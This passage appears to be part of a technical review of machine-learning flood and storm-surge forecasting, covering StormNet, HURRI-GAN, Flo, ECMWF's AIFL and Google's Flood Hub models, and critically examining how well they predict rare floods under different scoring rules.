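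The table shows how much StormNet reduced ADCIRC's root-mean-square error at three gauges.

| Gauge | Highest water level | Reduction, 48 hours ahead | Reduction, 72 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Key, Florida | about 2.5 m | 60% | 50% |
| Apalachicola, Florida | about 1.0 m | 65% | 52% |
| Galveston Bay, Texas | no noticeable surge | 73% | 59% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in error of more than 70% at 48 hours, matches only the gauge in Texas, far from the storm. At Cedar Key, the error at the highest water level fell by 35% at 48 hours and 29% at 72 hours, about half as much as the overall error did. If ADCIRC's forecast were 0.3 m too low at the peak, reducing the error by 35% would leave it about 0.2 m too low.

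That remainder can decide whether a warning is right. The US thresholds for minor, moderate and major coastal flooding are only 0.3 to 0.4 m apart. At Cedar Key, ADCIRC predicted a peak between the moderate and major thresholds, but the water rose above the major one. StormNet's corrected forecasts exceeded the major threshold only up to 15 hours ahead. That is enough time for a coastal flood warning, which NOAA issues 12 to 24 hours before serious flooding, but too short for a flood watch, which it can issue up to 48 hours ahead. At Apalachicola, StormNet correctly forecast minor flooding even 72 hours ahead, while ADCIRC alone predicted none.

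Modelling the links between gauges helped most where the surge was highest. Nader, Giaremis and colleagues compared StormNet with their earlier LSTM, which did not model these links. In 24-hour-ahead forecasts for the two days around landfall, the average error over all 16 gauges was almost the same, at 0.083 m for StormNet and 0.084 m for the LSTM. At Cedar Key, the errors were 0.125 m for StormNet and 0.196 m for the LSTM. At 36 hours ahead, StormNet's average error was about 12% lower.

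The ADCIRC water levels came from an archive of hindcasts, which are simulations of past storms that normally use the recorded track and winds. Two days before landfall, a forecaster has only a predicted track, and a small error in it can move the highest surge to another bay. StormNet learned to correct the errors that remain when the track and winds are known. The errors in a live forecast would probably be larger and less regular.

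### Places without a tide gauge

StormNet can correct the forecast only where there is a gauge. In *HURRI-GAN*, Nader, Majed and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the correction to the coast between gauges. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell them from real data, so that each improves by competing with the other. Given a location's coordinates, HURRI-GAN produces a series of offsets for it. They trained it on offsets that their earlier LSTM had predicted at the gauges.

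The researchers trained a separate model for each of six hurricanes (Matthew, Hermine, Harvey, Ida, Ian and Idalia). Each model was trained on about 90% of the gauges and tested on the rest, which the researchers chose from different parts of the coast. Because the training and test data came from the same storm, the results show how well the method fills gaps on the map during a storm it has data for, but give little evidence of how it would do in the next storm.

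The root-mean-square error of the generated offsets ranged from 0.08 m in Matthew to 0.20 m in Ian, the strongest of the six storms. These are the best results from several versions of the network, and the researchers picked each version by its error on the test gauges. In Matthew, the worst version had an error 69% larger than the best. A forecaster in a new storm would have no test results for choosing a version, so the typical error would be higher than the published figures.

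The errors were often larger along the storm's path. In all six hurricanes, the largest were mostly at US Geological Survey gauges, many of which are further inland on rivers or behind complicated coastlines. Water levels there depend on river flow and levees as well as the sea. These are also the places where surge and flooding from rain are most likely to meet, and ADCIRC simulations usually don't include rain.

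### Neural networks that replace the surge model

Other networks learn from the physics-based model's output and then forecast without it. To make up for the shortage of real storms, Zhao, Cerrone and colleagues (2025), in *Storm Surge in Color*, trained a network on ADCIRC simulations of 446 invented hurricanes on the Texas coast. It turns the water level into a coloured map and forecasts the next 48 hours of maps, much as a network might predict the next frames of a video. They tested it on the 10% of storms held out of training.

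The forecasts followed the simulated surge closely but were too low in all three detailed examples. Zhao and colleagues link this to training on squared error, which blurs sharp peaks. The colour scale is another limit, because it ends at 2.5 m and gives every higher surge the same colour. In Idalia, the surge reached 2 to 3.7 m on parts of the Florida coast. The test also gave the network the exact future winds of each storm.

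Kristensen, Matuszak and colleagues (2026) built *Flo*, a surge model for the North, Norwegian and Barents Seas, at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. They trained it on 16 years of output from a numerical surge model and compared both models with measurements from 98 tide gauges for 2010 to 2018. The root-mean-square error was 12.4 cm for Flo and 12.6 cm for the numerical model. For hours when the weather had moved the sea level by more than 30 cm, the errors were 16.6 and 16.7 cm, respectively.

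The test period included Storm Xaver, a winter storm of December 2013 that caused one of the five highest surges in a century in the German Bight. Flo's map of the surge at its peak differed from the numerical model's by less than 20 cm everywhere. Flo's surge heights were slightly lower in most places and higher in the waters between Norway, Denmark and Sweden, where the numerical model is known to be less accurate.

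Flo's very slightly lower average error may not mean its forecasts are better. Kristensen and colleagues think it comes from smoothing. A forecast with a sharp peak at slightly the wrong time adds error twice, once where it misses the real peak and again where it shows a false one. A smoother forecast adds less error.

Still, Flo came much closer to matching its physics-based counterpart in an extreme event than river LSTMs usually do. Surge may be easier to forecast because wind and air pressure cause most of it, and Flo receives both as inputs. River flow also depends on soil moisture, which nobody measures across a whole catchment. Kristensen and colleagues expect Flo to handle surges far beyond those in its training data as long as the same physics applies. In support of this, a version trained on only four years of data had an average error of 13.1 cm, hardly worse than the one trained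 on 16.

The evidence for hurricanes is weaker. Xaver was a broad winter storm, whereas a hurricane has stronger winds over a smaller area, and those winds can change direction within an hour. Flo used reconstructed winds and took the water level along the edges of its map from the numerical model. Kristensen and colleagues warn against generalising from one event.

### What a single storm cannot show

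One model outperforming another in a single storm is weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would each win about half the time. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only after about five wins in a row, which an equally good model would have about a 3% chance of achieving. Using many gauges doesn't solve this problem if they all recorded the same storm, as the 16 gauges in the Idalia test did. If the storm's winds made the model more accurate at one gauge, they probably did at the next.

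Researchers also choose the storm and the sites after the event, and they tend to pick storms that are famous or have good data. The hurricanes here all struck the United States, mostly its Gulf Coast, which has a dense network of gauges and one of the best-studied surge models in the world. A typhoon on a steep island with few gauges would be a very different test.

Missing gauge data is another weakness. A hurricane can wash a gauge away or cut its power, ending the record near the peak. Nader, Giaremis and colleagues dropped every gauge with a large amount of missing data in any one of their 13 storms, which left 16 for the whole Gulf Coast. The compound-flood study kept 84 of 172 water-level gauges in Houston and 285 of 466 stations in coastal Louisiana because the others had too many gaps. If gauges fail where the water is highest, the published errors leave out those places. Missing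 data would also affect a live system, since StormNet needs the latest offsets to make its next correction.

Cleaning the data can remove extremes too. For StormNet, the researchers deleted every offset more than three standard deviations from the average. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, for example, this would delete the hours when ADCIRC's error was more than 0.6 m from its average. Errors that large are most likely at the height of a surge. For HURRI-GAN, they removed whole gauges with unusual offsets. In *A Spatiotemporal Radar-Based Precipitation Model for Water Level Prediction and Flood Forecasting*, Dhankhar, Wittek and colleagues (2025) studied the July 2017 flash flood in the German town of Goslar, where the warning time was only 20 minutes. They smoothed the river's record by averaging eight readings taken 15 minutes apart, which flattens a short peak much as a daily average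 does.

High-water marks can fill some of the gaps because crews can survey them after every nearby gauge has failed. But a mark records only the highest level the water reached, so it can't show whether a forecast got the timing right.

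## How much of the error comes from the weather forecast?

A live flood forecast for three days ahead depends on three days of predicted rain. In ECMWF's tests of AIFL, more than half of the shortfall in skill at ten days came from the declining quality of the weather forecast. That figure covers all flows, and the share for flood peaks is probably different.

A small error in a storm's track can move the rain to another catchment. Suppose a hurricane drops 200 mm in a band 50 km wide, centred on a catchment of 200 square kilometres, which is about 14 km across. If the forecast track is 60 km too far west, the predicted band misses the catchment. The river model then forecasts no flood there and a large one further west, where little rain falls. With the same track error, the forecast would still put roughly 70% of the band's rain on a catchment of 20,000 square kilometres, which is about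 140 km across.

Large rivers also have the advantage that their water takes days to arrive, so a two-day forecast depends largely on rain that has already fallen. In a small, steep catchment, the flood follows the rain within hours, so any forecast further ahead than that depends almost entirely on predicted rain.

### Reanalysis in training, forecasts in use

A network learns how rivers respond to the rain in its training data, including any regular errors in that rain. Long training records come from reanalysis, while live forecasts use a weather model with different errors. AIFL was trained on ERA5-Land, ECMWF's reanalysis for land areas, but the live system runs on the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based weather model.

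Taccari and colleagues compared the two rainfall sources at 2,003 rivers by calculating how far, on average, the wet-day amounts in one would have to shift to match the distribution in the other. The median gap was 4.5% of the average wet-day rain. The gap exceeded 11.9% at a tenth of the rivers, and the largest was 63.8%. The two sources agreed best in North America and Europe and had more large mismatches in Africa and South America, so tests on US rivers may understate the problem elsewhere. The measure ignores timing, so the right amount of rain on the wrong day doesn't count as a mismatch.

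Training only on IFS forecasts would avoid the mismatch, but detailed IFS forecasts go back only to March 2016. AIFL therefore trains first on reanalysis for 18,588 catchments from 1980 to 2019, and then, with smaller adjustments to the weights, on IFS forecasts for 2,010 catchments from 2016 to 2019. Taccari and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones, testing all three on IFS forecasts.

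| Training | Median KGE |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis first, then forecasts | 0.663 |
| Forecasts only | 0.645 |
| Reanalysis and forecasts swapped at random | 0.604 |

The two-stage network did better than the forecast-only network in 56% of catchments. The lead is small, but three complete repeats of the two-stage training from different random starts all scored between 0.660 and 0.674. Taccari and colleagues attribute the lead to the thousands of additional catchments in the first stage of training.

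The second stage mainly helped the rivers with the worst forecasts. It raised the mean KGE from 0.21 to 0.44, but forecasts for the typical catchment got slightly worse, with a median change of −0.013. About 18% of catchments gained more than 0.1 and about 23% lost more than 0.1. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, where IFS rain peaks are too high, the first-stage network consistently forecast too much water, and the second stage corrected it. An agency responsible for a single river would have to check whether the second stage improves forecasts for that river.

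Google's model also trains on ERA5-Land for the years before its forecast archives begin. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reanalysis and forecast data are similar enough because ERA5 shares its physical model with ECMWF's forecasts, and GraphCast learned from ERA5. Random swapping did worst in the AIFL comparison, but Google substitutes data by period, so that result isn't direct evidence against its method.

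### The loss over ten days

AIFL achieved its median KGE of 0.66 under very favourable conditions. The network forecasts ten days of flow, but the test gave it a fresh one-day weather forecast for each of those days. To test real lead times, Taccari and colleagues kept the same weights and changed only the weather input, using IFS forecasts issued one to ten days ahead. The median KGE fell steadily from 0.66 at one day to 0.22 at ten, and the median NSE was below zero beyond day five.

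The shortfall from a perfect KGE grew from 0.34 to 0.78. Only the weather forecast changed, so its growing error accounts for more than half of the shortfall at ten days. This is a rough estimate, because KGE is not a sum of separate errors and even the one-day weather forecast has some error.

Taccari and colleagues report these lead-time results for the whole flow record, not for floods alone. On the rarest floods, an hourly LSTM underestimated the peak by more than half even with recorded weather, so the river model may be the larger source of error for these floods at short lead times.

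Almost all of the loss was in correlation. The average and the variability of the forecast flows hardly changed, so at ten days AIFL still produces floods of a realistic size, but often at the wrong time. This explains the negative NSE. If the forecast has the right average flow, then

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2$$

where $r$ and $\alpha$ are the correlation and the variability ratio from KGE. With the right variability, $\alpha$ is 1 and the NSE is $2r - 1$, which is negative whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

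The formula also gives forecasters an incentive to understate how much the river varies. For a correlation of 0.45, the NSE is −0.10 if the forecast varies as much as the river. If the forecast varies only 45% as much, the NSE rises to 0.20, the highest possible value for that correlation, even though the forecast floods are now far too small. The same change lowers the KGE from 0.45 to 0.22.

AIFL has little of this damping with lead time, probably because its second training stage used only one-day forecasts. It responds to rain predicted for day ten as if that rain were as certain as tomorrow's. Taccari and colleagues plan to train on forecasts with the matching lead time. If they keep the squared-error loss, the network will probably learn to respond less to rain forecast many days ahead, which would improve its NSE but lower the flood peaks it predicts.

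### Why AI weather models smooth out storms

AI weather models learn from decades of reanalysis to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, then repeat that step to forecast days ahead. Many, including GraphCast, are trained to minimise squared error, so their forecasts tend towards the average of the possible outcomes, as do those of neural networks that forecast rivers.

Suppose a storm will drop 200 mm on one of four neighbouring catchments, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one catchment is right a quarter of the time and otherwise wrong by 200 mm in two catchments, so its expected squared error, added over the four, is 60,000. A forecast of 50 mm on each has an error of 30,000. Training on squared error therefore favours forecasting moderate rain on all four catchments, even though the storm will be severe in one.

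The river model then makes the problem worse. If the soil in each catchment has room for 60 mm, the forecast 50 mm of rain causes no runoff, so the model forecasts no flood anywhere. In reality, 200 mm falls on one of the four catchments and 140 mm of it runs off. An ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that each represent one possible outcome, avoids this. If each of four forecasts puts the full 200 mm on a different catchment, running the river model on all four gives each catchment a 25% chance of a severe flood.

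Cohen and colleagues tested Google's current river forecast model with and without GraphCast's rain and temperature forecasts. At seven days ahead, adding GraphCast raised the median NSE from 0.50 to 0.64 on gauged rivers and from 0.37 to 0.48 on ungauged ones. It improved the correlation but made the forecast flows less variable, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to training on squared error. Some of the gain in NSE may therefore come from smoothing, though the higher correlation is a real improvement.

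At long lead times, AIFL, using rain from a physics-based forecast, predicts floods at full size but often gets their timing wrong. With GraphCast added, Google's model follows the river's rise and fall better but flattens it, so its forecasts cross flood thresholds less often. Taking the thresholds from the model's own simulated history doesn't solve this if that history is based on reanalysis rain, which is not smoothed in the same way.

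### Record-breaking weather

It is less clear whether AI weather models also fail because they can't predict conditions beyond their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then looked for cases that broke these records in 2018 and 2020. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately.

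The AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue that the results don't support such a strong conclusion. As with flood peaks, even an ideal forecast of the average outcome is too low on events chosen for being extreme, and the shortfall grows with the margin by which the event breaks the record. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also scoring the cases in which the forecast itself was above the record, and HRES still did better than the AI models. But that check can't separate a failure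 to extrapolate from smoothing, because the AI models they tested don't predict a range of outcomes.

Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022. They scored the probability each ensemble gave to a record at every place and time, so false alarms counted as well as misses. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and their advantage on heat was larger when records were broken by larger margins. Their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also reports that AI ensembles missed fewer heat records than the physics-based one.

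Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking of the models could reverse depending on whether the reference data was ERA5 or ECMWF's own analysis.

Neither study tested rainfall forecasts, which is their main weakness for flood forecasting. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Van Velthoven and colleagues also used grid cells 1.5 degrees wide, about 170 km at the equator, far larger than most catchments that flood quickly.

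### Heavy rain in AI weather models

A second reason AI models predict too little heavy rain is that most of them learn from ERA5, which itself contains too little. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) compared ERA5 with IMERG, NASA's satellite rainfall record, in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*. On the wettest 1% of occasions, ERA5 had less than half as much rain as IMERG across the islands of Southeast Asia, and notably less in India, Brazil, West Africa and parts of the United States.

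Laxmi is a version of ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS, with the same design but retrained on IMERG rain to test the effect of the training data. It produced days with more than 100 mm of rain 38% as often as IMERG, compared with 17% for the physics-based IFS and 4% for a version of AIFS trained on squared error. Laxmi produced no days above 300 mm, while IFS still produced them at about 10% of the observed frequency. These figures show only how often a model produces such rain, not whether it does so in the right place.

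Tropical storms also test whether a forecast puts the rain in the right place. For ten storms that made landfall in India in 2024 and 2025, Schmitt and colleagues took forecasts issued at least three days before landfall and scored the predicted probability of heavy four-day rainfall totals. For totals above 150 mm, Laxmi had the best forecast in seven storms, IFS in two and AIFS in one. Above 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS were each best in five. Laxmi also had the best forecast of more than 100 mm a day in four of five hurricanes that struck the United States. The test favours Laxmi because it uses the same satellite product that Laxmi was trained on, and that product has its own errors.

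AIFL and Google's model both use rainfall from ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, so their inputs probably contain too few extremely wet days. A river model trained on those forecasts can learn to correct for a consistent bias, but it can't restore a downpour that is missing from the forecast.

AI models can nevertheless predict heavier rain than their training data contains for a region. In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, put the peak rainfall at 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, while FuXi stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF found that its physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

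Sun and colleagues attribute the models' success to translocation, their term for learning from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. They found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. Neural networks that forecast rivers benefit in the same way when they are trained on many catchments. Translocation can't help with rain that is extreme by global standards, and Sun and colleagues found that the models forecast such rain poorly.

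The Dubai figures also come from ERA5, not from rain gauges. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm at Dubai Airport and a national record of 259.5 mm in 24 hours elsewhere. We would expect these readings to be higher than a 12-hour average over a wide area, because they were taken at single points over a longer period. But flooding in a small catchment depends on the local total, which can be far higher than a forecast that matches the area average.

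### Hurricane tracks and hurricane rain

AI weather models have been most successful at predicting hurricane tracks. The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. A hurricane researcher told Meszaros (2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*) that by the end of that season the model was among the best at predicting both path and strength. In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, more than 200 km further west, while DeepMind's model had predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Its forecast of the storm's strength was less accurate than the Hurricane Center's, which blends several models.

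A 200 km error in the track would put the heaviest rain over the wrong river basins, so this advance matters to flood forecasters. It also extends beyond one storm. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports that two operational AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

Tracks are easier to predict than strength. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet with and without Category 3 to 5 storms, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms. They measured strength by the pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hPa, whereas the actual pressures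 fell below 970. Its tracks were about as good as those of the version trained on all the storms. The large-scale winds that steer a rare hurricane are not themselves rare. Versions trained on strong cyclones from only one of two ocean basins did better in the other basin than the version trained on no strong cyclones.

FourCastNet is an older model that gives a single forecast, so the experiment is weak evidence of how DeepMind's current model would perform in an unprecedented storm. Underestimating a storm's strength would also affect surge forecasts more than rain forecasts, because surge depends directly on wind and pressure.

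Rainfall totals depend on much more than the storm's track. The rain may fall mostly on one side of the storm, and mountains can multiply it. Much of the rain falls in bands narrower than the grid cells of global weather models, which have to approximate the processes that produce rain. A cell 28 km wide covers nearly 800 square kilometres, about four times the area of the small catchment in the first example.

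A small error in the storm's forecast speed can also cause a large error in rainfall. Suppose a storm's rain area is 200 km across and drops 10 mm an hour. If the storm crosses a catchment at 8 km an hour, it rains there for 25 hours and 250 mm falls. At 5 km an hour, it rains for 40 hours and 400 mm falls. After a day, the two storms are only 72 km apart, a small track error for a forecast made several days ahead. But if the slower storm occurs and the river model was given the faster one, its input is missing 150 mm of rain, nearly all of which would run off soil that is already saturated.

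## How well do the global warning systems in use predict rare floods?

The global flood forecasting systems now in public use miss most floods of 10-year size or larger. Google's first global model caught about 34% of 10-year floods and 14% of 100-year floods under Google's own scoring rules, and about 6% of each under stricter rules. Those scores are for estimates of the current day's flow, so they exclude weather forecast error. Google has since replaced the model but has not published flood scores for the new one. ECMWF's AIFL gives few false alarms when scored against its own thresholds, but on a typical river it caught no 20-year floods.

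### Flood Hub and GloFAS

Google began forecasting floods with a 2018 pilot in India that relied on live river measurements, according to Hunt. A global model that needs no river measurements allowed Flood Hub to expand to more than 80 countries by 2023 and 150 by 2026. A notice on Flood Hub describes the flood conditions as approximate and for information only, and directs users to official sources.

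ECMWF runs GloFAS for the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service. Version 4, introduced in July 2023, has grid cells about 5 km across. Li and colleagues say GloFAS is meant to supplement local forecasts with broad guidance, especially on rivers that cross borders.

### Google's test against GloFAS

*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2024) compared the first version of Google's global model with GloFAS. The study used about 152,000 years of daily data from 5,680 gauged catchments, ranging from 2 square kilometres to 4.7 million.

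The researchers divided the gauges at random into ten groups and predicted the flow in each group with a model trained on the other nine. They also excluded the test years and a year on either side from training. The model had no flow records from any river on which they scored it, so the results describe its performance on ungauged rivers. They scored each river separately, using the model's own thresholds for the forecasts and allowing a timing difference of up to two days.

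GloFAS had an advantage because ECMWF had already calibrated it on some of the rivers and years in the test. The test used this existing version because recalibrating it ten times would have taken too much computing. Google's model also had an advantage, because it received satellite and rain-gauge products that GloFAS did not use. The test therefore compares whole systems and can't show how much of the difference in their results comes from the neural network.

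The table gives the share of rivers on which each system had the higher F1 score for the current day's flow.

| Flood size | Google higher | Equal | GloFAS higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 2-year | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5-year | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10-year | 49% | 27% | 24% |

Models often tie on rarer floods because each river has so few of them. The average record is 27 years long and holds only two or three 10-year floods, so two models that predict none of them both score zero.

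Nearing and colleagues also reported that, for floods up to the 5-year size, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as good as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. They made no such claim for 10-year floods. They had to use current-day estimates for GloFAS because version 4 had no complete archive of past forecasts. Google's archive covered 2014 to 2021, and a river has only one or two 5-year floods in eight years.

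The scores varied greatly between regions. For 5-year floods, Google's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific, while GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. In Asia, the two systems' scores did not differ significantly for 5-year or 10-year floods.

Agencies on ungauged rivers would benefit from knowing in advance how good the forecasts there are. Nearing and colleagues trained a separate model to predict this from catchment attributes such as area and evaporation. It correctly predicted whether a river's F1 would be above or below average about 73% of the time. But it couldn't predict whether Google's model or GloFAS would do better on a given river. In 68% of the cases where GloFAS was better, it wrongly predicted that Google's model would be.

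### Scoring the same forecasts by stricter rules

Nearing and colleagues claimed reliability for "extreme" floods, but their largest category was the 10-year flood. Li and colleagues used Google's released forecasts and code to score the forecasts again for 5,065 catchments. They applied thresholds from each river's records to the forecasts as well as the observations, required the forecast and the flood to fall on the same day, and added 50-year and 100-year floods, pooling the events from all catchments.

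| Flood size | Recall, original rules | Precision, original rules | Recall, stricter rules | Precision, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Requiring forecasts to match floods on the same day, with the thresholds unchanged, reduced the median F1 for 5-year floods from about 0.42 to less than 0.20. Changing only the thresholds also lowered F1, except for 1-year floods.

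Google's model still did better than GloFAS under both kinds of threshold, so the criticism does not reverse the original result. Li and colleagues argue that beating GloFAS is weak evidence that a forecast is good enough for warnings. National and regional agencies often use models calibrated to their own rivers, which frequently outperform global ones. Li and colleagues recommend testing Google's model against these local models, but did not do so themselves.

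They also give two reasons not to stop at 10-year floods. Emergency plans usually start at lower thresholds, but some use rarer floods, and Zambia's starts at the 20-year level. The difference between a 20-year flood and a 50-year one also matters after the first warning, when officials decide whom to evacuate and which infrastructure to protect.

Li and colleagues thank Google's researchers for commenting on a draft of the reassessment. Google does not appear to have published a reply.

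### How far the criticism holds

Even under Google's own, less strict rules, the model missed about two thirds of 10-year floods, and about two thirds of its alerts for them were wrong, so the central criticism still holds. The figures above 90%, which Li and colleagues emphasise, are less certain.

Same-day matching heavily penalizes small timing errors in daily data. If floods peak at random times of day, a forecast that is six hours off puts the peak on the wrong date in a quarter of cases, and one that is twelve hours off does so in half. Each wrong date counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The time-zone mismatch between weather data and river records adds to the problem. Taccari and colleagues gave AIFL each gauge's time difference as an input so that the network could learn to allow for it. A one-day allowance would be a reasonable compromise between the two rules.

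With the observed thresholds, the number of alerts per flood (recall divided by precision) is close to one for every flood size under the original rules. Under the stricter rules, it rises from 0.9 for 10-year floods to about six for 100-year floods, although the 1% precision is rounded, so the latter figure could be anywhere from roughly four to twelve. This excess is surprising because neural networks usually forecast peaks that are too low, which should lead to too few alerts.

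The excess probably comes from rivers where the model got the overall volume of water wrong. On the made-up river whose 100-year flood is 117 mm a day, a model that doubles every flow will forecast a 100-year flood about once every six years. A network can easily make such errors without local records, and thresholds from the model's own history remove them. So the stricter scores partly measure errors in volume, which matter to an engineer who needs the flow in cubic metres per second but much less to a forecaster who issues warnings from the model's own thresholds.

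Nearing and colleagues withheld each test river from training, so although these rivers have gauges, the scores already measure how well the model does without local records. The argument that confidence has to come first from gauged rivers therefore doesn't quite fit this test. The model should do better on rivers whose records it trained on, but neither paper reports by how much for rare floods.

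The results for 100-year floods come from the roughly 260 catchments that had one. If each had a single such flood, a recall of 6% means that the model predicted about 16 of them. With so few floods, the true recall could be between 3% and 9%, and the range is wider if one storm flooded several of the catchments.

In 27 years of records, a catchment has about a 24% chance of at least one 100-year flood, so we would expect some 1,200 of the 5,065 catchments to have had one, far more than 260. The number is probably low because hydrologists estimate the 100-year flood from the same short records, so a very large flood raises the threshold it has to exceed. The floods that still exceed it are extreme outliers or, in some cases, errors in the record. Both are harder to forecast than an ordinary 100-year flood, so the scores may be somewhat pessimistic.

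Li and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings. But 100-year alerts are rare, even at a precision of 1%. Six alerts for each of 260 floods would be about 1,600 alerts over roughly 136,000 years of river records, or one per river about every 90 years. For 10-year floods, the stricter scores imply one false alarm per river about every 12 years. If the false alarms are concentrated on rivers where the model gets the volume wrong, people there would see them much more often.

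### Google's second version

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published their evaluation of version 2, the model that now produces Flood Hub's river forecasts. It was trained on data from 15,923 gauges, up from 5,680. They tested it on about 1,220 rivers for 2016 to 2023, withholding each test year and the years on either side from training. The table gives the median NSE with and without GraphCast's weather forecasts.

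| Model | Gauged, current day | Gauged, 7 days ahead | Ungauged, 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Version 2 without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Local records matter more to the new model. The typical river lost 0.12 of its current-day NSE when Cohen and colleagues withheld its records from training, compared with 0.07 without GraphCast. At seven days, the losses were 0.10 and 0.07. (These are medians of the losses on individual rivers, so they differ from the gaps between the medians in the table.)

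On ungauged rivers, the entire improvement came from adding GraphCast's weather forecasts. Version 1 and version 2 without GraphCast both had a median NSE of 0.37 at seven days, even though version 2 had a new design and nearly three times as many training gauges. This matters for Flood Hub because many of the countries it serves have few gauges.

Cohen and colleagues' main claim is that version 2 extends the "reliable" lead time by six days on gauged rivers and by one day on ungauged rivers. They count a lead time as reliable if version 2's NSE is not significantly worse than version 1's NSE for the current day. On ungauged rivers, version 1's current-day estimates missed about two thirds of 10-year floods, even under Google's rules.

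The larger training set may also explain part of the six-day figure. Dai Yamazaki, who refereed the paper by Cohen and colleagues in the journal's public discussion, pointed out that some test rivers may have been ungauged for version 1 but gauged for version 2. If so, part of the gain would come from new local records, and Yamazaki asked for separate results for those rivers.

The evaluation of version 2 reports NSE and the components of KGE over the whole flow record, but no precision, recall, peak error or timing error for floods of any size. The second referee, Wenzhong Li, objected that emergency managers need the size and time of the peak, and that the paper tests daily river flow, which is only one part of a warning system. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz of BOKU University in Vienna noted that Google had reported scores for 1-year to 10-year floods for version 1. They asked for the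 same scores for version 2, along with errors at the peak for each lead time, with and without GraphCast.

The published scores don't show whether version 2 catches more rare floods than version 1. GraphCast raises the correlation, which should help with timing, but it also smooths the flow, which may lower the peaks. Yamazaki recommended publication after revision and asked Cohen and colleagues to discuss both effects, or at least to acknowledge that they had not tested flood events. They had not replied in the discussion by November 2026. Google has released the model's past forecasts, so other researchers could calculate the missing scores, as Li and colleagues did for version 1.

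The paper shows that the forecasts are least accurate in dry catchments, where flow rises sharply and predicting it depends almost entirely on getting the rainfall right. They are most accurate in wet, snowy or densely vegetated catchments. On ungauged rivers, version 2 improved on version 1 by less where lakes and reservoirs cover more of the catchment.

### AIFL's flood alerts

Taccari and colleagues scored AIFL's flood alerts on 2,003 gauged rivers from January 2021 to September 2024. They required the forecast and the flood to fall on the same day. They used weather forecasts issued only one day ahead, so the results are close to the best the system can do. The table gives recall and precision for two sets of forecast thresholds, AIFL's own and those from the river records.

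| Flood size | Recall, AIFL's thresholds | Precision, AIFL's thresholds | Recall, observed thresholds | Precision, observed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2-year | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 5-year | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 10-year | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 20-year | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50-year | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

When AIFL used its own thresholds, about 14% to 16% of its alerts for floods up to the 5-year size were false alarms. Its precision was perfect for rarer floods only because of a lack of alerts.

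Taccari and colleagues do not say how many floods the test included. It covers about 7,500 river-years, so we would expect very roughly 750 floods of the 10-year size, 150 of the 50-year size and 75 of the 100-year size. The true numbers may be much lower if the thresholds are too high, as they seem to be in Google's data.

The scores are most likely medians over rivers. They can't come from a single count over all the rivers, because the recall for 20-year floods with observed thresholds is zero, yet the precision is 0.12, so some alerts must have been right. If the scores are medians, a recall of zero means that AIFL caught no such floods on at least half of the rivers that had one, though it may have caught some on the others.

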